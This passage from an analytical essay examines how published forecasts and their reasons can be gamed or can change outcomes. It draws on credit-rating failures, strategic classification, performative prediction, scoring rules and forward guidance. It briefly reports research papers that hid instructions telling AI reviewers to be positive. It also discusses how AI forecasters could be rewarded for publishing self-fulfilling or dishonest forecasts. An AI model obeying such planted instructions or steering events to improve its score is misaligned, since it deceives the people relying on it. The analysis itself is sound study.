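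These accounts don't show how common the practice was. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for broader evidence in 531 deals backed by corporate loans and found that the deals were very similar. Four combinations of rated slices accounted for 63% of the deals, and in the middle half of deals, the AAA slices made up between 68% and 75% of the total. They "speculate" that banks were all using the same model to get the highest rating at the lowest cost.

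That is plausible, but similar deals are weak evidence of gaming. Investors may prefer a standard product that they can compare quickly, as Benmelech and Dlugosz also suggest. Their figures show that banks often made the top slices safer than S&P's model required. The median AAA slice could withstand defaults of 48.5% of the pool, while the model required 40.6%. The BBB slices were closer to the minimum, at 28.2% against a required 26.2%.

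Emails in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, an April 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, give a more direct view. The report describes a 2007 deal called Vertical, which UBS had asked S&P to rate. One slice was failing the cash-flow test by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). After another day's work, an S&P analyst found a mistake that had made the test too strict, and the deal passed. The mistake may have been genuine, but analysts have little reason to look for mistakes that make the test too lenient when a deal passes. S&P rated the top three of the nine slices AAA. By January 2010 it had lowered all nine to D, the grade for debt in default.

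Banks also resisted changes to the agencies' rating models. A Citigroup banker who had been marketing a deal under S&P's old model wrote that the bank would comply with the new one if the deal passed, but "will ask for an exception if we fail". A Morgan Stanley banker asked for a period in which S&P would rate deals under either version, which would have let the bank choose the one that gave the better result.

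### How much of the failure was due to disclosure

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. But many of these downgrades would probably have happened even if no bank had ever seen a rating model.

The models were poor to begin with. They relied on data from years when US house prices were rising, and that data included few of the riskier mortgages that lenders were now selling. S&P's former head of CDO ratings told the Senate investigators that the company had set the correlation between defaults on mortgage securities at 40 out of 100, when 80 or 90 would have been more accurate. S&P knew about some of the weaknesses. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter, 2010) describes a study of 2.8 million loans that suggested by early 2004 that S&P's mortgage model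 was underestimating some risks. In three successive budgets, Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, asked for money to build a new model from that data, and S&P refused each time.

S&P also did not check the loan data that banks sent it, so a bank with false information about its borrowers could get a good rating without studying the formula. The banks paid for the ratings, an arrangement that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations dates to around 1970. If one agency was too strict, a bank could take its business to another.

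Corporate-loan deals are a useful comparison because banks could get the software for those too. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that, in data from one of the three big agencies, 78.6% of the AAA ratings on deals backed by mortgages and similar assets had fallen by July 2009, compared with 30.0% for loan deals. If the disclosed model had been the main problem, the two shares should have been about equal. The difference suggests that the assets and the assumptions about them mattered more, although gaming may have been easier with mortgages because the models missed more of the risk.

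### Ratings that went beyond the model

For 916 deals from 1997 to 2007, Griffin and Tang also compared the share that the agency's model would have allowed to be AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA, and found a result that gaming can't explain.

| Deals | AAA share allowed by the model | Added by the agency | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all deals | about 63% | 12.1 points | about 75% |
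| Fifth with the lowest model result | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the highest model result | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

The agency exceeded what its model allowed in 84% of deals, and its additions were largest where the model had allowed least. Griffin and Tang tested several possible justifications, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance, and found that they explained little. Deals with larger additions were later downgraded more severely. The journal version, Griffin and Tang (2012), reports the same pattern.

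A bank that got a bigger AAA slice than the model allowed didn't need to game the model for that part of its rating, because the extra came from the agency's discretion. Disclosure made it possible to measure that discretion. Griffin and Tang first built a simple simulation using averages for each pool. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's own, so the published description of the model was broadly accurate. The agency's data then gave them the model's result for each deal, which they could compare with the final rating. If the agency had published only letter grades, outsiders couldn't have known whether the model was bad or analysts had overruled a good one.

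A senior Moody's executive wrote in October 2007 that published criteria "put boundaries on rating committee discretion", but added that there was usually plenty of latitude within those boundaries. To see how the agency used that latitude, outsiders needed the model's result for each deal as well as the published criteria.

Disclosure also helped an outsider find an error. In March 2006 a manager at the investment firm Aladdin Capital noticed that the new CDO Evaluator treated two companies in the same region as correlated if they were in different local industries and uncorrelated if they were in the same one, which was obviously backwards. S&P staff already knew, and had decided to wait for the next update to fix it. Disclosure lets outsiders point out mistakes, but a company with no reason to hurry may not fix them promptly.

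Griffin and Tang's study also came too late to help the debt's buyers. The agencies sold detailed data on these deals to professional investors through online services, so some investors could presumably have made a similar comparison before the crash. Many had reasons not to look closely, since regulators and pension funds' own rules often required a high rating, whether or not it was accurate.

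### What agencies have to publish now

After the crisis, lawmakers required more disclosure from rating agencies rather than telling them to hide their models. Moody's itself had argued in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that disclosing how agencies work and how well their ratings perform is the most direct way for the market to judge them.

Since June 2015, the SEC's Rule 17g-7 has required agencies to publish a form with each rating. Among other things, it must give:

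- the version of the method and the main assumptions behind it
- the data the agency relied on, and its view of their quality
- the limits of the rating and what it leaves out
- the five assumptions that would change the rating most if they were wrong, with examples of their effect
- how often debts with that rating have defaulted in the past.

The fourth item resembles the sensitivity analysis that EU law requires for many investment recommendations. Publishing it is quite safe when the assumption is about something no single bank can change, such as national house prices, but riskier when it is about something the bank chooses, such as which loans go into the pool.

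A separate SEC rule from 2009 requires a rating agency to record its reason for any material difference between a model's result and the final rating, if the model was a substantial part of the process for rating a pooled deal. But the agency only has to keep that record for the regulator, so the public still may not see the comparison that made Griffin and Tang's study possible.

The EU requires credit rating agencies to publish about as much as any forecaster has ever had to. A regulation dating from 2009 makes them disclose their methods, models and key assumptions. Since 2013 they have also had to publish proposed changes to a method and give outsiders a month to comment. The rules are strictest for ratings of governments, each of which must come with a free research report explaining the assumptions, limits and uncertainties. When the rating changes, the report must also explain how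 factors such as growth, inflation and debt contributed, give the weight of each, and summarise the minutes of the committee that made the decision.

A notice from Moody's (2022) names the methodology behind each group of ratings, with its publication date and a link. Moody's *Director and Shareholder Affiliation Policy* (2025) bars staff from discussing with outsiders how a proposed methodology would affect particular ratings. So anyone can read the general method, but a bank shouldn't get private advice on how to satisfy it.

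It is hard to say whether the disclosure rules have made ratings more accurate. The economists Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in 2015 that after the US passed the Dodd-Frank financial reform law in 2010, agencies gave companies lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades carried less information. They attribute this to agencies protecting their reputations. Their data end before the Rule 17g-7 form was introduced, so they don't show its effect. Governments default so rarely that a difference in the accuracy of their ratings could take decades to show up. The rules are sensible, but they are not proof that publishing reasons improves forecasts.

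### When secrecy makes the errors worse

Computer scientists have studied this problem in general terms. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Moritz Hardt and colleagues describe it as a game in which a designer publishes a rule and people then respond to it. Someone with features *x* can present themselves as *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*), and chooses the *x′* that gives the largest value of

*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

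where *f* is 1 if the rule accepts them and 0 if it doesn't. The best rule for the designer takes this response into account.

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and only those who deserve 60 or more will repay. Applicants can inflate their score without becoming more reliable, and a loan is worth the cost of inflating it by up to 20 points. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 60, everyone who deserves more than 40 will get a loan. If it publishes a cutoff of 80, people who deserve 60 to 80 will inflate their scores and pass, while those who deserve less than 60 will find it too expensive. The lender then makes no mistakes, even though everyone knows the rule, but many good borrowers have to spend money to look better than they are.

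Secrecy can fail because applicants hear who got a loan and who didn't, and guess the cutoff. If they knew nothing at all, they wouldn't know what to inflate, and a secret cutoff of 60 would work perfectly. But suppose the lender hides a cutoff of 80 and applicants come to believe it is 70. Those who deserve 60 to 70 inflate their scores to 70 and fail. Those who deserve 70 to 80 think they are safe, so they do nothing and also fail. The lender has now rejected every good borrower between 60 and 80. Lowering the cutoff to 70 wouldn't fix this, because it would also let in people who deserve only 50 to 60 and have inflated their scores to 70.

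In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity", and show that it can be large even when people guess the rule almost correctly. Hiding a rule doesn't always add error, and a designer who misjudges how hard it is to fake the inputs could do badly with a published rule too. Still, the result undermines the assumption that hiding a method must make it more accurate.

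The rating agencies could have used a stricter test to allow for gaming, as the lender does with its cutoff of 80, but their customers would have objected and some would have gone to a competitor. The theory assumes that the designer wants to be right, but an agency that also wants to keep its market share may not respond to gaming even when it sees it.

Another option is to use inputs that are hard to fake. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well students will do partly from the number of books in their home. Once families know this, they can buy books. A model that used exam results would be harder to game, and a student who worked to improve them might learn something.

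### What this means for AI forecasters

There seems to be no documented case of someone using an AI forecasting system's published rationale to game it. That is only mildly reassuring, since these systems are new and few large payments depend on them yet.

People have tried similar things with other targets. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. In November 2025 somebody made an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of the front line in Ukraine, shortly before the prediction market Polymarket was due to settle a bet using the map. The edit may have been unrelated to the bet, but the market's rules named the map, so anyone who wanted to change the result knew what to edit.

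A forecasting system is easiest to game when it relies on something that an interested party writes. In the cold forecast, Intercept can change its roadmap, but it can't change the fifty-year record of failed vaccine research. Suppose companies publish a short roadmap 80% of the time when their product will arrive within three years, and 20% of the time otherwise. If 10% of products arrive that soon, a short roadmap should raise the forecast from 10% to 31%.

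Companies then learn that the system uses roadmaps, and half of those that would have published a long one publish a short one instead. Short roadmaps now come from 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, so a short roadmap should raise the forecast only to 14%. A system that hasn't been adjusted for this change will still give 31%. Adjusting it will make its forecasts right on average, but it will still have lost most of a useful signal. The developer can find the problem by comparing forecasts with outcomes if the questions resolve in a few months, but not if they are about 2040.

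How much a developer gives away depends on whether it publishes an occasional rationale or its general method. A single rationale mostly helps people influence later forecasts on the same question. A car manufacturer gains little from knowing that FutureSearch read Intercept's roadmap. A general rule, such as giving company roadmaps a lot of weight, would be useful to every company with a product to announce, and would stay useful until the developer changed the system. Even if the developer never states such a rule, a competitor or lobbyist can find it by having a language model look for patterns across thousands of published rationales.

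Publishing only the prediction makes gaming harder, but not by much if anyone can buy a forecast. An interested party can run the question several times, change something on its website and run the question again. Detecting a five-point change in the forecast would cost between about $160 and $2,240, depending on how much the forecasts vary from run to run. Either sum is trivial for a bank with a $300 million deal. S&P let banks do something similar when it gave them its software, except that here the bank pays for each attempt. A developer could limit repeated questions or look for suspicious ones, whether or not it publishes the reasoning.

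The incentive depends even more on what people do with the forecast. Banks cared so much about AAA ratings because other people's rules depended on them. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite a survey of 200 pension plan sponsors and investment managers in which 75% had a minimum rating for the bonds they bought, and note that at least 44 SEC rules and forms used ratings in 2008. A bond just below a cutoff was worth much less than one just above it. If a foundation funded only projects with at least a 10% forecast of success, applicants at 9% would have the same reason to adjust their roadmaps, even if the system published only the number. The foundation could weaken the incentive by letting funding rise gradually with the forecast.

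The overrides in Griffin and Tang's study give AI companies a reason to publish their general method along with its result for each question, before and after any correction. A company that corrects 8% to 2.5% by a fixed formula can then show that it used the same formula on every question, including those where a customer or an investor would have preferred a different answer. This disclosure gives little help to anyone who wants to game the system, because knowing the formula doesn't let anyone change its input. The names of particular sources are more sensitive. If an interested party can easily rewrite a source, the company could save a dated copy when it makes the forecast and withhold the source's name until the question closes, while still publishing the reasons that nobody can manipulate.

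## How a published forecast changes what it predicts

When banks rearranged mortgages to get a better rating, they changed the forecast without making the mortgages safer. Publishing a forecast can also change the event itself. If a well-known AI system gives a bank a high chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the forecast. Computer scientists call such a prediction performative.

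People can react to a forecast whether or not it comes with reasons, so a company can't keep its forecast from affecting the outcome by withholding them. But publishing the reasons may change how people react, and therefore which forecast is correct.

### Three kinds of reaction

Let *p* be the published forecast and *g*(*p*) the probability of the event once people have seen it. The forecast is correct if *g*(*p*) = *p*, and such a *p* is called a fixed point. If nobody reacts, *g* is the same whatever the company publishes, so there is exactly one correct forecast. In the three invented cases below, people do react.

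Suppose a start-up needs investors, who are more willing to invest when the published forecast of its success is higher. If the forecast gives a probability *p*, the start-up's actual chance of success is *g*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.6*p*. The forecast is correct only if *p* = *g*(*p*), which gives *p* = 0.1/(1 − 0.6), or 25%.

Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the published forecast puts its chance of failure below 30%, and the bank then has a 5% chance of failing. If the forecast is 30% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure is 90%. A forecast of either 5% or 90% would therefore be correct if published.

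In the third case, from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), no forecast is correct. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large COVID outbreak is above 50%, and this always prevents the outbreak. Otherwise they do nothing and the outbreak happens.

| Published forecast | Start-up succeeds | Bank fails | Large outbreak |
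|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 5% | 100% |
| 60% | 46% | 90% | 0% |
| 90% | 64% | 90% | 0% |

The bank is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on track records. If a company published a 90% chance of failure for each of a hundred such banks, about 90 would fail. Its forecasts would be well calibrated, and nobody could tell from its record that about 95 of the banks would have survived if it had published 5%.

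In hospitals, too, predictions can change what happens to patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the prediction. Other models predict which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can arrange follow-up care. If the care works, the patient stays at home and the model looks wrong. A hospital that judged the models only by accuracy might keep the harmful one and drop the useful one.

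### Finding a correct forecast

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who read a forecast can act in ways that make it wrong. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Herbert Simon answered him in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in separate work that year. They used fixed-point theorems from topology to prove that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it.

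For a single probability, the proof uses the difference *g*(*p*) − *p*, which can't be negative when *p* is 0 or positive when *p* is 1. If *g* has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some *p*, and that *p* is a correct forecast. The outbreak has no correct forecast because officials go from doing nothing to full distancing at exactly 50%. If they tightened the rules gradually, so that *g*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

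The proof doesn't show how to find that forecast. An obvious method is to publish a forecast, see how often such events happen, and publish that frequency next time. For start-ups like the one above, a forecast that started at 10% would move to 16%, then 19.6%, then 21.8%, getting ever closer to 25%. With gradual distancing, a forecast that started at 20% would move to 80%, then back to 20%, and so on forever.

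*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied the same method for machine-learning models, which developers often retrain on new data. In one example, a bank charges high interest to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. A 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, notes that a machine-learning model makes a prediction for each person based on that person's features, while the older economic work considered one public forecast.

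The 2020 framework represents a model by its parameters, θ. The distribution map, *D*(θ), gives the data that result when people act on that model's predictions. The performative risk is the model's average error on those data:

PR(θ) = average of *ℓ*(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

where *ℓ* is the error on one case. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produced, so retraining would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all, with each model judged on the data that it would itself produce.

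Retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes slightly, γ measures how sharply the error function curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast that function's gradient can change. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the theorem gives no guarantee if any of its assumptions fails.

For one probability and squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is the largest absolute slope of *g*. The start-up's slope is 0.6, so the method works. With gradual distancing, the slope is −1, so the condition fails and the forecasts go back and forth. In the bank example, *g* jumps at 30%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will settle, but it still does after one step. Starting at 20% leads to a forecast of 5%, while starting at 40% leads to 90%, so the company's first guess could decide whether banks fail.

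Perdomo later removed the requirement that people react smoothly, which matters because people often use cutoffs, as when school counsellors give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level. He showed that a forecaster can always learn to make calibrated predictions from enough cases, if necessary by choosing at random between two nearby forecasts. This requires many cases in which people react in the same way. That is plausible for students, but there will be only one forecast of whether colds halve by 2040.

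### When calibration and accuracy disagree

Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Perdomo gives an example in which the event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% will be almost perfectly calibrated, because the event happens about half the time. But the forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens, and their Brier score is 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing would get by always forecasting 50%.

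If the forecaster instead published 0% every time, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and the Brier score would be 0.01. Publishing 100% every time would give the same score, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should use the influence its predictions have on events. That is reasonable for hospital readmissions, where everyone wants the same result. But if the event is a war, the forecaster would score equally well by causing it or preventing it.

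The Brier score also stops being a proper scoring rule. The expected score is still (*p* − *g*)² + *g*(1 − *g*), where lower is better, but the second term now depends on the forecast. For the start-up, the honest forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.1875. A forecast of 0% scares off investors, which cuts the chance of success to 10% and gives an expected score of 0.10. The forecaster therefore gets a better score by publishing a wrong number that hurts the company.

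The temptation is smaller when people react less to the forecast. If the start-up's chance were *g*(*p*) = 0.225 + 0.1*p*, the correct forecast would still be 25%, and the forecast with the best expected score would be about 22%. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that stable and optimal models are close together under certain conditions on the error and the reaction. Without such conditions, according to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a model's stability has little bearing on whether its performative risk is low.

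Harford quotes Carissa Véliz as saying that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. The Brier score gives a forecaster with enough influence a similar incentive to bring about what it predicts. Current AI systems probably don't do this deliberately, because a system that learns from questions whose answers are already fixed can't influence those answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes other ways the behaviour could arise. A system might compare possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, or competition might favour companies whose forecasts happen to be self-fulfilling.

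### How large the effects are

Whether this matters in practice depends on how strongly people react to forecasts. The best-known evidence is about elections. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes showed people forecasts of a race either as expected vote shares or as a candidate's chance of winning. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain of the result, and many confused it with vote share, though the two can be very different. If forecasts of vote share are typically off by three points, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote has about a 95% chance of winning.

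They also ran a game in which voting cost money and players gained if their side won. Players voted less when the forecast gave one side a high chance of winning. This is good evidence that probabilities can discourage people from voting, but a game for small sums leaves out habit, duty and most of the other reasons people vote.

A fall in turnout changes the result only if it affects one side more than the other. Suppose a candidate leads by 52% to 48% and a confident forecast discourages only that candidate's supporters from voting. Almost 8% of them would have to stay at home for the candidate to lose the lead. In a race of 50.2% to 49.8%, less than 1% would be enough. But an accurate forecaster would give a probability near 50% in such a race, so few supporters would feel safe staying at home. A forecast is therefore most likely to change the result when forecasters are overconfident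 about a close race.

Published forecasts may have affected two votes in 2016. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, notes that betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance of winning on the day of Britain's EU referendum, and that major forecasts gave Hillary Clinton an 84–90% chance of winning the US presidency that October. Remain and Clinton both lost. Confident supporters may have stayed at home, but a 75% favourite loses one time in four even without such an effect. Nechepurenko treats the cases as only suggestive and cites earlier research that found the effects of public forecasts to be mixed and often overstated.

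Nechepurenko's own argument is mainly about donors, journalists and party leaders, who pay more attention to probabilities than voters do. Many donors may privately doubt a candidate but keep giving because they don't know what the others think. A public prediction-market price gives them something to coordinate on. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, Polymarket's price on Biden withdrawing rose from about 19% to 50% in about a day. Donors could see that price, but they had also seen the debate, so nobody can say how much the price influenced them.

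Nechepurenko proposes an index to predict which price changes will influence people. The index is the product of three scores, one for whether the change lasts, one for whether traders agree on its direction, and one for whether many traders contributed to it. Trump's price rose by 11 percentage points after the debate, but only two of those points remained four hours later. It also rose by 11 points after the attempt to assassinate him in July, and the whole rise lasted. The index is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt. Some of the inputs are rough guesses, though, and the paper doesn't check the index against donations or votes. Nechepurenko says the size of the effect "remains an open empirical question".

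A forecaster can be influential without being accurate. Nechepurenko cites a study of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle, in which 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Polymarket was the most widely quoted of the three. The platforms offered different questions and had different rules, so these figures may exaggerate the differences in accuracy.

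Credit ratings can affect a borrower more directly, because some loan contracts raise the interest rate after a downgrade. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of default at its current rating, but a downgrade would raise its interest payments enough to make the chance 10%. If the two ratings stand for default rates of 2% and 10%, either one would be accurate. In *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2013), Gustavo Manso concluded that agencies should consider a rating's effect on the borrower's survival as well as its accuracy. In his model, even when the agency is accurate, a small piece of bad news may lead to a downgrade of several steps or to immediate default.

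Manso's paper presents a mathematical model, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. Something similar happened to the insurer AIG in September 2008, when downgrades forced it to hand over billions of dollars in extra collateral. The US government rescued it the next day. AIG had already lost heavily on mortgage debt, so the downgrades worsened an existing crisis.

AI systems now publish forecasts that might provoke a much larger reaction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. In September their median was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. If governments responded to the 6% estimate by regulating AI more strictly, the true chance might fall. Many readers would consider that the best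 possible outcome for the forecast, but it would be almost impossible to tell whether the forecast had helped lower the risk or had been too high all along.

### What the reasons add

Nobody seems to have tested whether a forecast published with reasons changes events more than the same forecast without them. The rest of this section is therefore analysis, with some evidence about parts of it.

Publishing the reasoning behind a forecast could change how people react to it in at least three ways. The reasoning could make the forecast more persuasive, reveal a problem that someone can fix, or help readers account for the forecast's own effect on the outcome. The table applies each to the start-up, using invented figures.

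| What the company publishes | Chance of success | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number | 0.1 + 0.6*p* | 25% |
| Reasons that make the number more persuasive | 0.1 + 0.7*p* | 33% |
| Reasons that reveal a problem the start-up can fix | 0.2 + 0.6*p* | 50% |
| Reasons that help investors allow for the forecast's influence | 0.1 + 0.3*p* | 14% |

The correct forecast depends on what the company publishes with it. A company that calculates 25% and then adds a rationale could make its own number wrong, even if every sentence in the rationale is true.

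Danry and colleagues' experiment with news headlines suggests that reasons are persuasive, while Choi and colleagues' experiment with pension advice was inconclusive. Both experiments measured what people believed or chose on a screen, but a reader who becomes more pessimistic about a bank may still not move any money.

The strongest argument for publishing reasons is that they can show people how to change the outcome. If a patient is likely to get sicker because they often forget to take their medicine, for example, someone can help them remember. But the same information also helps people who want to prevent a good outcome. If a company forecasts that a new railway will probably open on time and names one disputed permit as the main risk, the railway's opponents will know which permit to challenge.

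Helping readers allow for the forecast's influence is harder. A company could write that it puts the start-up's chance at 25%, but that the figure would be lower if the forecast weren't going to attract investors. An investor who cares only about the product could then disregard that effect. This approach works poorly for a bank, because even depositors who know that the bank is sound have a good reason to withdraw if they expect others to panic. A company that wants to calm them would do better to mention deposit insurance, if there is any, because insured depositors don't need to care what the others do.

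Hospitals could test this fairly easily by randomly showing staff either a patient's risk of readmission or the risk with reasons, then counting how many patients are readmitted. If 15% were readmitted when staff saw only the risk and 13% when they also saw the reasons, a trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. It would need more if patients on the same ward received similar care.

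### Forecasting each response separately

A company can avoid some of these problems by forecasting what will happen under each response. In the outbreak example, Boeken and colleagues replace the single forecast with two. The chance of a large outbreak is 100% if officials don't impose distancing and 0% if they do. Both forecasts remain correct after officials read them and impose distancing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly gives a separate temperature projection for each path that emissions might take.

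This works only if the forecast has no other way of affecting the outcome. Suppose residents read "100% without distancing" and start staying at home voluntarily, which cuts the chance of an outbreak without official rules to 60%. The published 100% is now wrong, and the company should have made its forecast depend on residents' behaviour too. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without more knowledge of how the system works, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only if the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome.

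A conditional forecast can easily miss this requirement, as the dashboard of AI risks shows. Forecasting Research Institute also asks the models to assume that AI becomes more capable over the next six months than they expect, reaching their own 75th-percentile forecast. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 then rise by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. Governments could still react to either figure. The accompanying white paper also has preliminary forecasts for different policies, which come closer to removing the influence of publication on the outcome.

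Conditional forecasts also don't give the overall chance of an outbreak, which many readers, such as insurers, want. That chance depends on how likely officials are to act. If the forecaster predicts that too, officials may react to the forecast and again change the outcome it predicts. Forecasters can sometimes avoid this problem by looking only a week or two ahead, because new rules take time to affect the number of cases.

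It is also unclear how well AI systems make conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the models that did worse on conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's test seemed to misunderstand what such a question was. FutureSearch's mistake in the Bright Line Watch survey may have been similar. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions but expected it to improve gradually. The institute plans to publish a new benchmark within months.

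Researchers there are also testing whether AI can tell what causes what. They use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see how the result differs, which nobody can do with an election.

AI does better when a question describes an experiment precisely. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models had to predict the effect of each treatment, such as a cash payment, without web access. This is close to making two conditional forecasts, one with the treatment and one without, and randomisation ensures that the difference between them is due to the treatment.

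On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points for an outcome that happens half the time. Its mean squared error was 39% lower than that of simply predicting the average effect found in the other papers. The models' ranges were also about as reliable as they should have been. The weakness on conditional questions therefore doesn't seem to be a general inability to predict the effects of actions, although a registered trial is much better defined than "if the Democrats win".

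A company could use this ability to estimate how people will react to its own forecasts. *Outside the Echo Chamber* proposes a similar method for machine-learning models, in which a developer first models how predictions change the data and then chooses the model that should do best. An error of 2.7 percentage points would probably be too large for a close election, since a change in turnout of less than one point could decide the result.

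### Rewarding honest forecasts

Even a forecaster who understands conditional questions perfectly may have a reason to lie. Hudson explains this with an example from earlier work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose a minister wants to prevent a strike. Plan A has a 50% chance of working and plan B 25%. The minister will choose whichever plan gets the better forecast and pay the forecaster according to the Brier score for that plan.

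If the forecaster is honest, the minister chooses plan A, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that plan A has only a 20% chance, the minister chooses plan B, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.1875. That score is better because failure under plan B is easier to predict, but the minister ends up with the worse plan. The lie about plan A never counts against the forecaster, because nobody tries plan A.

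Hudson's solution is to have two forecasters compete and pay each one according to

rival's Brier score − own Brier score

Suppose a minister consults two forecasters and chooses the plan to which either of them gives the highest chance of success. One falsely gives plan A a 20% chance, and the other honestly gives it 50%. The minister chooses plan A. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar does worse by 0.09, since lower scores are better. Steering the minister towards plan B wouldn't give either forecaster an advantage, because an easier question improves both scores equally. A forecaster who exaggerates plan B's chances to get it chosen would also score worse than an honest rival.

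Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, the minister chooses the best plan and both forecasters are honest about it. The main results assume that the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters never do. If two AI systems shared a mistaken belief about plan A, both would expect a payment of zero and mislead the minister. This could easily happen, because AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. In Hudson's experiments, training models to compete in this way made them more accurate and could remove manipulation they had already learned, but the experiments used a very simple artificial environment.

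Different companies must also run the two forecasters. If one company runs both, its payments always add up to zero, so it gains nothing from honesty. A company that has bet on the strike can earn more from the bet than it loses on the score. Competition also doesn't determine which forecast is published when either of two would prove correct. If both forecasters give the bank a 90% chance of failing, both are right and neither loses anything.

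Boeken and colleagues suggest two other ways to reward honesty. The first is for the minister to pay the forecaster mostly for a good outcome, with a small bonus for accuracy, so that both want the better plan. The minister would then have to assign a number to how good each outcome is, which is often difficult. The second is to score only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, (*p* − *g*)², so that a forecaster gains nothing by making events more predictable. For the start-up, the honest forecast of 25% gets the best score.

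Nobody can observe an event's true probability *g*, but two similar events are enough to estimate the gap between *g* and the forecast *p*. If the outcomes *o*₁ and *o*₂ are independent and have the same probability, the average value of (*p* − *o*₁)(*p* − *o*₂) equals (*p* − *g*)². A company that forecasts hospital readmissions could score itself this way by pairing similar patients, but the method wouldn't work for a presidential election, which happens only once.

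Published reasons help most with forecasts that cannot be scored. Once the minister has chosen plan B, no outcome will show whether plan A had a 20% chance. But if the forecaster publishes the reasons for the 20%, someone who knows the unions can at least check them before the minister decides.

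## What central banks learned from publishing forecasts and reasons

For decades, central banks have published forecasts that change what people do. If a central bank predicts that its interest rate will be higher next year, lenders may raise fixed mortgage rates the same day. Economists use the term "forward guidance" for a central bank's public statements about the likely future path of its own rate. Some central banks publish a number for each quarter, while others offer a few words or an account of what would change their minds. Comparing them helps to separate the effect of a number from the effect of the reasons behind it. The US Federal Reserve became more open from the 1990s until June 2026, when a new chairman reversed course.

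### A forecast or a promise

People can respond to the same interest rate forecast in opposite ways, depending on why they think the central bank chose it. If a bank announces during a recession that it expects to keep its rate at zero for two years, a manufacturer might conclude that the bank foresees two bad years, and cancel a new factory. Or the manufacturer might conclude that borrowing will stay cheap even after the economy recovers, and build it.

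Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, named the two readings. Delphic guidance, after the oracle at Delphi, is only a forecast. Odyssean guidance, after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast, publicly commits the bank to a future action. The conference draft, *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (2012), explains why a bank needs to bind itself. The bank promises to depart from its usual policy, which it prefers, so it will be tempted to break its word once the economy recovers.

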